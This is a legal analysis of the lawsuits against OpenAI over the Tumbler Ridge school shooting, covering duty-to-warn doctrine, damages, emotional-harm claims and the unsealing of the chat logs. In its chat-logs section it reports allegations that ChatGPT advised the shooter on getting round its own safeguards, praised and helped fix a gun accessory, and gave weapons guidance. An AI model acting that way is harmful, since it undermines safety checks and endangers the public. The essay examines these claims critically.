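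Rice has accused OpenAI of "reckless disregard for public safety", but under section 3294 he will have to show that the disregard was conscious. The complaints come closer to that standard. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. That would not by itself prove conscious disregard, because someone can consciously decide not to call the police while honestly believing that the user is unlikely to hurt anyone.

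The alleged motive is supposed to fill that gap. If an executive believed the investigators' warning but refused to call the police because the publicity might hurt OpenAI, a jury could well find that despicable. If the same executive thought the threat was too vague to justify sending police to a teenager's home, the decision might have been negligent, but it would be hard to call it malicious. So Kwon's denial that public relations played a part could matter even if the plaintiffs prove that the investigators recommended a referral.

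Section 3294 also restricts when a company must pay for an employee's misconduct. The employer must have authorised or ratified the conduct, itself been guilty of malice, oppression or fraud, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the employer is a corporation, the knowledge or conduct must be that of "an officer, director, or managing agent".

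The California Supreme Court defined a managing agent in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) as an employee with substantial independent authority whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. A job title or the power to supervise people is not enough. But the court found that a manager responsible for eight convenience stores and at least 65 employees qualified, so a managing agent does not have to be near the top of the company.

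Lehane would very probably qualify as an officer or managing agent because he leads a department, but "someone in his chain of command" might not. A mid-level communications manager who blocked one referral would have exercised influence without setting policy, so the plaintiffs would need to show that someone more senior authorised or ratified the decision. Altman's alleged approval would help them do that. He is plainly an officer, but his approval would count as ratification only if he knew what had happened and what made it so bad. A brief mention that another account had been banned would not be enough.

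Kwon's account both helps and hurts OpenAI on this point. If trained reviewers applied fixed criteria that left them little discretion, they were probably not managing agents, and their mistake alone would not expose OpenAI to punitive damages. But Kwon says the people who define the standards report to him, and decisions about when OpenAI calls the police look very much like corporate policy. The plaintiffs could therefore drop the theory about Lehane and argue that senior managers knowingly adopted a threshold that would leave dangerous users unreported. They would still have to prove that those managers understood the danger.

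The September plaintiffs have an advantage over some of the bereaved families in seeking punitive damages. In California, relatives who sue for wrongful death generally cannot recover punitive damages on that claim. Section 3294 makes an exception when the defendant has been convicted of a felony for the killing, which does not apply to OpenAI. A victim's estate may be able to seek punitive damages on the claim the victim would have had, but only if the victim survived the injury at least briefly. Rushlow and the other survivors are suing over harm to themselves, so these limits do not apply to them or to Maya Gebala.

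In April, Edelson said his clients would probably seek more than US$1 billion, according to CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Seven suits were on file at the time, and the lawyers expected many more. US$1 billion divided equally among the 37 plaintiffs who had sued by early September would come to about US$27 million each.

The US Constitution limits how much of that could be punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that the limit may be as low as one to one when the compensation is substantial. An award of $27 million would need to include about $2.7 million in compensation at nine to one, or $13.5 million at one to one. A billion-dollar total is therefore possible in theory, but only if juries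 put a very high value on the plaintiffs' injuries.

An individual plaintiff can hope for far more in punitive damages in California than in Canada, as Rice's firm pointed out when it explained the April suits. The firm said that the largest punitive award in Canadian history was C$1.5 million, which overlooks at least one class action. In 2015 a Quebec judge ordered tobacco companies to pay about C$131 million in punitive damages, though the amount per person was tiny because the class included hundreds of thousands of smokers. The comparison with Canada assumes that California law governs the claims, which OpenAI may dispute even if the cases stay in California.

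### The failed mediation

Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. The Canadian Press reported that he called on Altman "to be good to his word" and spare the plaintiffs from reliving the attack in court. He also argued that the collapse of the talks showed why governments could not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

Eby may be right that OpenAI ended the talks, but he probably overstated how much that contributed to the new suits. Tumbler RidgeLines reported that when the lawyers filed the first seven suits in April, they had promised at least two dozen more, so the September suits were already planned by then. A settlement might have made them unnecessary, and the failure of the talks may well explain why the lawyers filed when they did.

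The province was also preparing for a legal dispute with OpenAI. Its attorney general, Sharma, had announced in July that it had retained lawyers, according to The Canadian Press. On 2 September she said OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm, and that promises by Altman and O'Leary had not led to meaningful action for the people most affected. She added that it was "not too late" for the company to show a genuine commitment to them.

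OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Eby's accusation that it had abandoned mediation. The report of Eby's remarks included Kwon's assurance that the company would "continue to engage in good faith", but Kwon had written that before Eby spoke, and he was referring to the litigation in the fuller version that OPB quoted.

In his published remarks, Eby did not say when the talks took place, what either side offered or why the talks failed. Mediation is usually confidential, which may explain the lack of detail. OpenAI may have refused to make a serious offer or found the plaintiffs' demands unreasonable, particularly if they were anywhere near US$1 billion. Either side can ordinarily leave mediation without settling, and federal evidence rules generally prevent both sides from using settlement offers to prove or disprove liability. The breakdown gave Eby a political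 argument against OpenAI, but it is unlikely to help the plaintiffs prove their case.

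## Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

Negligence is the plaintiffs' most direct claim over OpenAI not calling the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reported that the company and Altman filed a motion on 18 November asking Judge Corley to dismiss all 41 cases. Their main answer to this claim was that neither of them had a duty to warn the police of impending violence. They also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. By then, the plaintiffs included the local school district as well as the survivors, the families and the province.

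### The parts of a negligence claim

To win a negligence claim under California law, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

In a negligence case, the judge decides whether a duty exists and the jury usually decides the rest, so Corley can rule on duty before the parties exchange evidence. If she finds that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the claim that it was negligent in not warning anyone will fail, even if its investigators urged the company to call the RCMP.

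The plaintiffs have a stronger case on breach, which depends on how a reasonably careful company would have acted. According to McIntyre, they allege that two of the people who read the chats saw Van Rootselaar as a credible threat to others and advised OpenAI to alert Canadian authorities. A phone call would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. The company can reply that its staff disagreed about a hard case and that it applied its referral threshold, but a jury could find the threshold itself careless.

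Causation depends largely on whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The bereaved and the wounded can easily show damage, but this is harder for people who escaped physical injury. If the province and the school district want OpenAI to repay public spending, they may struggle, because California courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage.

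All this assumes that California law governs the claims, which OpenAI may dispute.

### The general rule and its exceptions

People in California must take reasonable care not to injure others, but they usually have no duty to protect a stranger from a third person. Suppose a man in a bar overhears someone planning a shooting and goes home without telling anyone. Most people would think he had behaved terribly, but the victims generally could not sue him, because knowing about the danger is not enough to create a legal duty. This is a serious problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because much of their best evidence is about what OpenAI knew.

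In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained how judges should handle exceptions. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The court said a judge must first look for a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect. If there is one, the judge then considers whether policy reasons, which cannot create a duty on their own, justify limiting it.

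The athletes' claim against the Olympic Committee failed because the committee had no special relationship with them or their coach. A lower appeal court had already allowed their claim against the governing body, which was in a position to control the coach. So the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar, helped create the danger, or took on the task of protecting people and did it carelessly. Showing that calling the RCMP would have been easy and sensible will not be enough.

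### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

The best-known exception comes from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. Moore sent the campus police a letter asking them to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

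In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tarasoff's parents to pursue a claim against the therapists. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient, so it applied even though the therapists had never treated Tarasoff. The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether they had done enough.

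The plaintiffs can readily compare Moore's superior to OpenAI's global affairs team, which they accuse of overruling professionals who wanted to act. But the decision also helps OpenAI, because the court rejected the claim that the campus police should have warned Tarasoff. The police knew about the threat and had spoken to Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff.

The California legislature limited therapists' liability in 1985 through section 43.92 of the Civil Code. A psychotherapist is now liable for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat.

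*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that only permit them to disclose threats. The remaining four have not recognised a duty in any form.

### Whether ChatGPT was enough like a therapist

Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, cited the duty of psychotherapists in a filing on 29 October. According to McIntyre, he argued that OpenAI had a comparable duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist to some people, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI and Altman responded in their November motion that neither they nor ChatGPT are "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law.

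That is true, but it doesn't defeat Stacey's argument. The judges in *Tarasoff* based the duty on a relationship, nine years before the legislature passed section 43.92, and judges can in principle recognise other relationships that are similar enough. The statute also protects psychotherapists from lawsuits, and OpenAI can't claim that protection if it is not a psychotherapist. Still, it would be odd for a chatbot company to owe strangers more than a psychiatrist does, so a judge who extended *Tarasoff* to OpenAI would probably apply the statute's limits too.

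*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) helps OpenAI. The parents of a 24-year-old man who died by suicide sued a church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not licensed therapists, had no duty to refer him to one. Their knowledge that he was in danger did not create a special relationship, and the court worried that liability would discourage people from offering counselling. A person who confides in ChatGPT seems closer to the young man in *Nally* than to a hospital patient like Poddar. Stacey could reply that *Nally* concerned a danger to the person receiving counselling, not to others, and that liability is less likely to discourage a technology company than a church from talking to troubled people.

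OpenAI also had limited control over Van Rootselaar. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court explained that a duty to control a dangerous person depends on a relationship that gives the defendant some ability to control them, such as a parent's with a young child or an employer's with staff at work. OpenAI could read Van Rootselaar's chats and close her account, but it could not keep her at home or take away her guns. A therapist doesn't have much more control over an outpatient, but can start the process of committing them to hospital.

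The ban in June 2025 complicates this further because, as far as OpenAI knew, Van Rootselaar was no longer its customer when she attacked the school. The plaintiffs can answer that any duty arose when the reviewers read the chats, and that closing the account did not end it. A therapist who learned of a murder plan could hardly escape the duty to protect the victim by dropping the patient.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that a duty to protect may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because therapists must break a strict obligation of confidentiality to warn someone, while AI companies have weaker obligations. She notes in Fortune (2026) that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a warning would betray the user, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had a special relationship with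 Van Rootselaar. The *Tarasoff* court had to overcome confidentiality as a reason against imposing a duty. A man who overhears a murder plan in a bar has no obligation of confidentiality, but he still has no duty to report it.

ChatGPT's large number of users is another reason for caution. If OpenAI had a special relationship with everyone who opened an account, the general rule would hardly apply to companies like it. Stacey's argument is narrower because it covers only people who used the chatbot somewhat as they would use a therapist. He would have a better chance with an even narrower version, limited to cases where trained staff had read a user's chats and judged them dangerous.

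### Whether the victims had to be identifiable

Lior describes Tarasoff as a victim identified by name. According to the court, Poddar did not name her, but Moore could readily have worked out who she was. A therapist's duty to warn therefore requires some way of knowing who is in danger, but not a name.

The California Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county released a violent young offender into his mother's custody although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he got out. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police, the neighbourhood's parents or the offender's mother. They lost, largely because the offender had made a general threat against a large group and had not singled out their son.

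*Thompson* is a serious problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if Van Rootselaar wrote in June 2025 only about shooting people in general. Their case would be much stronger if she mentioned the school. It is a small school in a small town, so a judge could reasonably treat the people inside as identifiable victims. Section 43.92 covers "victims" in the plural and does not require the patient to list them.

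The plaintiffs can also argue that a rule about identifiable victims makes little sense when the obvious step is to call the police. To report Van Rootselaar, OpenAI needed to know who she was, but not whom she might attack. But the parents in *Thompson* lost even though they had complained about the failure to tell the police. The plaintiffs would have to distinguish that case on other grounds, for example that the judges were also concerned about discouraging counties from releasing and rehabilitating offenders, and OpenAI had no comparable public role.

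According to Lior, courts have disagreed since *Tarasoff* about how closely a threat must point to a particular victim. Some have required only that the harm be foreseeable, while others have required a closer connection between the danger and the victim.

Another California lawsuit against OpenAI avoids much of this difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman, suing as Jane Doe, who says the company knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chat logs. She alleges that OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If her allegations are true, OpenAI had access to the names, so her case is closer to *Tarasoff* on this point than a case involving threats against unnamed people.

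### What the staff review changes

OpenAI can't easily say that it knew nothing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its employees had read the chats and considered calling the police. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward for this reason. In Florida, where a woman is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company denies any duty to warn and says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

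OpenAI's review does not clearly establish a duty to warn under existing California law. The reviewers had information about a dangerous person and presumably some skill in judging it, but so did the campus police in *Tarasoff*, and the court held that they had no such duty. Unless Corley finds that OpenAI has a special relationship with its users, the review would mostly help the plaintiffs prove breach, rather than duty, by showing that the company understood the risk.

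The plaintiffs could instead argue that OpenAI took on a duty by looking for violent users. In California, someone who volunteers to protect others must use reasonable care, but carelessness alone does not make the volunteer liable. The plaintiff generally has to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the volunteer had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims, or that people were hurt because they relied on the volunteer. For example, a man at a beach who offers to watch a family's children in the water can't wander off without telling the parents, because they may have stopped watching.

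OpenAI's conduct is hard to fit into this rule. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that the company had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, so nobody took fewer precautions because of the review. The RCMP did not forgo an investigation of her in the belief that OpenAI was dealing with the problem. OPB quotes a blog post in which the company said it notifies the police about "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but OpenAI published the post in April 2026, after the shooting. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban increased the danger by driving her out of sight, but she returned to ChatGPT with a second account.

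The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that OpenAI helped create the danger. A defendant who helps create a danger owes the ordinary duty of care, so the plaintiffs wouldn't need to prove a special relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk, even though the teenagers were driving.

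If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her prepare, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI was more like the radio station than a bystander who kept quiet. OpenAI can cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), in which the federal appeals court for California held that a social networking site owed no duty to a man who had used it to find a drug dealer and died after taking heroin that contained fentanyl. The judges reasoned that the site's recommendations and notifications worked the same way whatever users were discussing.

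Corley has to give *Dyroff* weight, but ChatGPT writes its own answers rather than just connecting people with one another. That difference is probably the plaintiffs' best argument for a duty, because they would not need to persuade her to extend *Tarasoff*. But the argument depends on what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, and a duty to design a chatbot carefully would not necessarily include a duty to report its users.

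### The policy arguments

If Corley finds a possible basis for a duty, she will have to consider whether policy reasons count against it. California judges decide this using factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), including how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was, and what burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community.

The 2018 *Regents* decision is a useful comparison for the plaintiffs. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory after staff had known about his delusions for months. The court held that universities have a duty to protect students from foreseeable violence during classes and related activities. The judges noted that colleges had already developed ways to identify and manage dangerous students, so a legal duty would add little to their burden. OpenAI likewise already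 had software to flag violent chats and people to review them. But the university had a special relationship with the student who was stabbed, whereas OpenAI had no prior connection with most of the people in Tumbler Ridge Secondary School.

Lior supports a duty for AI companies but acknowledges serious objections. Even trained psychotherapists find it hard to predict violence, and a company's reviewers may have less expertise. People often say violent things online, so a company that had to report threats could send the police to the homes of many harmless users. It might also watch its users more closely, and governments could misuse the data it collected. Lior therefore proposes a narrow duty focused on conversations that automated systems have already flagged.

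Under Lior's proposal, a company has a duty only once it knows about a threat, so it could avoid the duty by not looking. Lior acknowledges this problem but expects that courts would refuse to reward companies for deliberately ignoring serious harm. They might, but that is far from certain in a legal system that usually gives people no duty to protect strangers.

The law professor Eugene Volokh raised a broader objection in *Tort Law vs. Privacy* (2014). He warned that negligence lawsuits can push companies to gather and disclose more private information, because judges and juries may come to treat surveillance as part of reasonable care. This concern applies well to OpenAI, because after a massacre a jury sees the one warning the company failed to give but not the pointless police visits that a looser standard for reporting would have caused. That is a good reason for judges to set clear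 limits on a duty to warn, but a weaker reason to reject the duty entirely in a case where the company's own specialists had allegedly read the chats and asked it to call the police.

No California precedent directly resolves whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Because this is a matter of state law, Corley has to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule. She cannot send the question to that court, but the federal appeals court could do so later.

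### Emotional harm without a gunshot wound

Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn, many of the September plaintiffs face another obstacle, because they are suing mainly over emotional harm. Courts worry that a single violent event can distress an almost unlimited number of people, including those who only watch it on the news. California therefore limits who can recover for emotional harm caused by negligence. The rules differ for bystanders, who suffered because someone else was hurt, and direct victims, to whom the defendant owed a duty personally.

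The leading case on bystanders is *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989). A driver hit Maria Thing's young son while she was nearby. She did not see or hear the accident, but her daughter told her about it, and she ran to the road and found him bloody and unconscious. The California Supreme Court held that she could not recover damages for her distress. To recover, a bystander must be closely related to the victim, be present when the injury happens and be aware at the time that it is happening. The distress must also be serious, and worse than a witness with no connection to the victim would be expected to suffer.

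Deidre Rushlow would almost certainly fail this test. She had taught some of the children who died, but except in unusual circumstances the court limited close relationships to parents, siblings, children, grandparents and relatives who live in the same household. The plaintiff who was in a classroom with her nephew would probably fail too, unless he lived with her. Siblings qualify, but a student who feared that a sibling was dead could not recover as a bystander if the sibling was unhurt.

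The plaintiffs do not need to have known about OpenAI's alleged role at the time of the attack. In *Downey v. City of Riverside* (2024), a mother heard her daughter's car crash over the phone. She sued the city and nearby property owners, alleging that they had made the intersection dangerous. The California Supreme Court held that she needed to be aware that her daughter was being injured, but did not need to know that the defendants had helped cause the injury.

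Rushlow has a better argument as a direct victim. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that a plaintiff can recover for emotional distress without a physical injury if the defendant breached a duty to the plaintiff. With rare exceptions, the breach must have threatened the plaintiff with physical harm. In a statement provided by her law firm and quoted by CFJC Today, Rushlow recalled "the sound of continual gunshots" as she and her colleagues shielded children. If OpenAI had a duty to protect the people Van Rootselaar might attack, it is hard to see why that duty would exclude Rushlow just because no bullet hit her.

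*Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983) supports this view. A man shot a woman beside her young son after allegedly telling his therapists that he meant to harm her. The California Supreme Court let the boy's claim against the therapists for his emotional injuries proceed, reasoning that a young child was likely to be near his mother and in danger if someone attacked her. People in a school are even more obviously at risk if someone threatens to attack it. But the court relied on the therapists knowing who the mother was, so *Hedlund* will be much less helpful if Van Rootselaar never identified a target.

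California's lower appeal courts have ruled differently on claims by people who narrowly escaped harm. In *Wooden v. Raveling* (1998), judges allowed a claim by a woman who feared for her life when a collision sent a car onto her property. A year later, in *Lawson v. Management Activities*, other judges rejected claims by car dealership employees who had watched a plane crash nearby and feared it would hit them. The judges in *Lawson* worried about making defendants pay everyone frightened by an accident.

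Rushlow's situation seems closer to *Wooden*. Van Rootselaar was shooting people inside the building where Rushlow worked, and Rushlow could reasonably have believed she would be next. OpenAI would have a better argument against someone in a distant part of the school who learned only afterwards how close the danger had been. Because each of the thirty has a separate case, a court could allow some of these claims and reject others according to where the person was and what they heard or saw.

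Those who qualify would still have to prove serious distress, which means more than a reasonable person could be expected to cope with. That should not be difficult for a teacher who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after a massacre. But OpenAI could argue that a direct victim should receive compensation only for the fear she felt for herself, not for her grief over the children who died. Rushlow's lawyers would presumably reply that nobody can divide her suffering that way.

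## What the chat logs show and the ruling to unseal them

Whether OpenAI had a duty to anyone in Tumbler Ridge may depend on what Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT and what it replied. The public has seen only excerpts of those conversations, mostly from two articles that the journalist Mark Follman published in Mother Jones on 24 September and 19 November 2026. On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the logs made public five days later, with some passages about weapons and a few other parts redacted.

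### What Mother Jones reported

Before September, outsiders knew little more than the general subject of the chats. In April, Mother Jones (2026) could describe the flagged activity only as "scenarios that involved gun violence". Follman later quoted some messages word for word and described others. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* that he did not disclose his sources for the first article. Owen (2026) noted in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* that the second relied on several unnamed sources.

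| When | What the logs reportedly contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First account, by June 2025 | Van Rootselaar sought advice about mass killings, with a famous shopping mall as the target | Follman's description |
| Second account | ChatGPT advised her on getting round its own safeguards | Follman's description and quoted messages |
| Second account, apparently | ChatGPT discussed how deadly a gun would be in a crowded classroom | Quoted messages |
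| September 2025 and later | ChatGPT praised a gun accessory she had made and helped her improve it | Quoted messages |
| Around the same time | She discussed homemade explosives, suicide and fantasies about mass shootings | Follman's description |
| Date unclear | She identified herself as a minor with mental health problems | Corley's ruling |

The mall is the most important detail for judging OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to call the police. Follman reported that the company closed the first account because of the requests about the mall. If he is right, Van Rootselaar had named a real target, one of the details OpenAI seems to have looked for under its old referral criteria. That makes the decision harder to defend, although a reviewer might have taken a teenager's questions about a famous mall for fantasy.

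The same detail could hurt the plaintiffs, because *Thompson* requires an identifiable victim and nobody reading about a mall would have worked out that the people in danger were at a school in Tumbler Ridge.

The shooter wrote the later messages after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers could not have seen them in June 2025. The messages are little help in judging whether the company should have reported her then. They are more relevant to the accusation that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, which OPB lists among the plaintiffs' claims, and to why OpenAI's software did not alert anyone to the second account.

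Some of the quoted replies are very damaging if accurate. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." According to Owen, she uploaded a photo of a 3D-printed gun accessory with "Jess" on it in September 2025, and ChatGPT replied, "That's super cute." It later offered to help with a fault in the part.

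Some coverage claimed more than these messages show. Joveski (2026) is headlined *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, but its summary refers to weapons accessories. Armed with Reason (2026) wrote in *GVPanorama* that ChatGPT had helped Van Rootselaar "build the guns". The full logs may support that claim, since Corley mentions guidance on making explosives or other weapons, but the messages Owen quotes concern an accessory. It is unclear whether Van Rootselaar used the accessory in the attack.

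### How far to trust the excerpts

The quoted messages are better evidence than the descriptions because anyone with the logs can check them word for word. But they reached the public through anonymous sources whose motives are unknown, and Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. McIntyre reports that the logs run to thousands of messages. Journalists tend to pick the most alarming ones, so the excerpts don't show how often ChatGPT refused a request or urged Van Rootselaar to get help.

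Corley's ruling gives the articles some support. According to CP24, she wrote that press coverage had already made many of the communications public. A judge dealing with the real logs would be unlikely to write that if Follman had invented the quotations, though she may not have compared them line by line.

The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI did not respond to multiple requests for comment on the September article. Follman was also still trying to get answers from the company, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the quotations are accurate, because companies facing dozens of lawsuits often avoid discussing the facts in public.

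Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, wrote that the chatbot seemed to have been the teenager's close confidant in the months before the attack. That would support Mark Stacey's argument that ChatGPT played the role of her therapist. But this is Dupré's reading of Follman's article, and someone can talk to a chatbot for months without treating it as a therapist.

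Canadian politicians also reacted to the September article. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, called the account "horrifying", and his office said he had not known of these specific conversations. OpenAI representatives had met him in February to discuss the case, apparently without showing him the messages. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, wrote to the federal government asking it to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Eby said criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate, but Sharma said it was up to the RCMP whether to pursue them.

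### Why court filings are normally public

American courts presume that the public may read what the parties file. The US Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy court records in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978). The main reason is that people can't judge whether a court is acting fairly without seeing what it is deciding on. Documents that the two sides exchange while preparing a case, such as a company's emails, can stay private, but the presumption usually applies once somebody files them with the court.

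The leading decision on sealing in California's federal courts is *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). A newspaper sought documents from a police detective's lawsuit against his employer, and the US government tried to keep some of them sealed. The federal appeals court ruled for the newspaper. It held that a party who wants to seal documents filed with a motion that could decide the case must give compelling reasons, backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in access. Documents that have little to do with the merits can be sealed under a lower standard, "good cause".

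A compelling reason to seal records can be a trade secret or a risk that someone will use the records to spread libel or gratify private spite. Embarrassment or the prospect of more lawsuits is not enough by itself. For example, a restaurant chain sued over food poisoning could probably seal its sauce recipe, but not an inspector's report of rats in the kitchen, even if the report might drive customers away.

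The party also has to connect its reasons to particular passages. In *Kamakana*, the judges found the government's reasons insufficient because it had named general categories of sensitive information without explaining why each document belonged in one. OpenAI's request had a similar weakness because the company wanted to seal all of the chat logs.

### How Corley answered the arguments

Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden" of showing compelling reasons, according to CP24. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already reported so many of the messages. This is sensible, since sealing a message that newspapers have printed protects very little. But press coverage alone would be a poor reason for releasing everything, because anyone who wanted to defeat a sealing request could then leak a few pages and argue that the material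 was already public. Corley avoided this problem by also examining OpenAI's other reasons.

One of these was the RCMP's continuing investigation of the shooting. Police may need to keep evidence confidential to avoid influencing witnesses or alerting a suspect. Van Rootselaar is dead, but prosecutors have charged James Cody Bryant with conspiring with her, so the concern had some basis. However, Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. The police are much better placed than OpenAI to know what might harm their investigation. They have also probably had the logs for some time. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark told The Canadian Press in September that every company that had received a request for information had complied, although he did not say directly whether investigators had read the chats.

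OpenAI also relied on British Columbia privacy law, which generally restricts how companies use and disclose personal information. Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference". She wrote that the motions had been pending for more than a month and that "no British Columbia entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest". This part of her reasoning is less convincing than the part about the police, because the person whose conversations were logged and her mother are both dead, and it is not obvious who would have come forward. But OpenAI still had to explain which rule protected the logs and why that rule should bind an American court, and Corley found that it had not.

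The company's last argument concerned the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that generally prohibits providers of electronic communication and storage services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This could become the most widely cited part of her decision, because the same question will arise whenever someone seeks another person's chats as evidence.

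There are reasonable arguments on both sides. Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, where a company carries a message from one person to another. Someone who types to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own software, so the company looks more like the message's recipient than its carrier, and the Act allows disclosure with a recipient's consent. But people keep years of private conversations in their accounts, much as they keep old emails, and the Act covers some companies that store data for customers. Corley found only that OpenAI had not made its case, and her ruling does not bind other judges, so a company with a fuller argument might still succeed.

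The plaintiffs, not OpenAI, asked Corley to redact "potential minor sexual content" from the logs, and she refused. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had "identified herself as a minor" with mental health problems, and that it had allegedly answered the user's requests for violent sexualised fantasies.

According to her description, Van Rootselaar also gave her age, which OpenAI's public explanations left out. If she gave it on the first account before the ban, the reviewers could have known that she was a minor. If she gave it only on the second, the disclosure is irrelevant to the decision in June 2025. The released logs should settle this if they are dated.

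### What becomes public on 8 December

Corley granted only narrow redactions, all requested by the plaintiffs. The redacted material includes conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The case for hiding these conversations is strong, because a reader could use the instructions to hurt someone, and the public can learn that ChatGPT gave them without seeing the details.

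The weapons conversations will therefore stay out of the release on 8 December. Corley told the parties to meet within 14 days to work out a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing them under seal. If that period runs from the date of her ruling, they have until about 17 December. OpenAI could ask the federal appeals court to halt the whole release while it challenges the decision, since winning an appeal after the logs are public would do the company little good.

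It is unclear whether the plaintiffs plan to amend their complaints to include the logs. They could do so before the release, because they must have seen at least some of the messages to propose redactions, and they could file sensitive passages under seal. Federal rules generally let a plaintiff amend once without permission within 21 days of a motion arguing that the complaint describes no legal wrong. For OpenAI's motion of 18 November, that period would end on 9 December, the day after the release. A plaintiff who has already used this right or misses the deadline would need OpenAI's consent or Corley's permission, which judges often give at this stage.

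Amending could also be risky for the plaintiffs. When a complaint relies heavily on a document, the judge can usually consider all of it, and need not accept an allegation that the document plainly contradicts. If ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar many times to seek help, OpenAI would want Corley to read those messages alongside the ones Follman quoted.

The sealing decision does not resolve OpenAI's motions to dismiss. Corley has yet to rule on whether the company had a duty to warn, whether the cases belong in British Columbia, or whether the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot. McIntyre reports that OpenAI wants those conversations to have the same protection as books and video games. Even if the logs are public, a jury may not see them. If there is a trial, OpenAI could still object to particular messages under the rules of evidence, for instance by arguing that the risk of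 inflaming jurors outweighs the messages' value as evidence.

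## The claims that ChatGPT itself contributed to the attack

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI released a defective product, ChatGPT, whose answers reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts, and that the company aided and abetted the shooting. These claims could proceed even if Corley finds that OpenAI had no duty to call the police.

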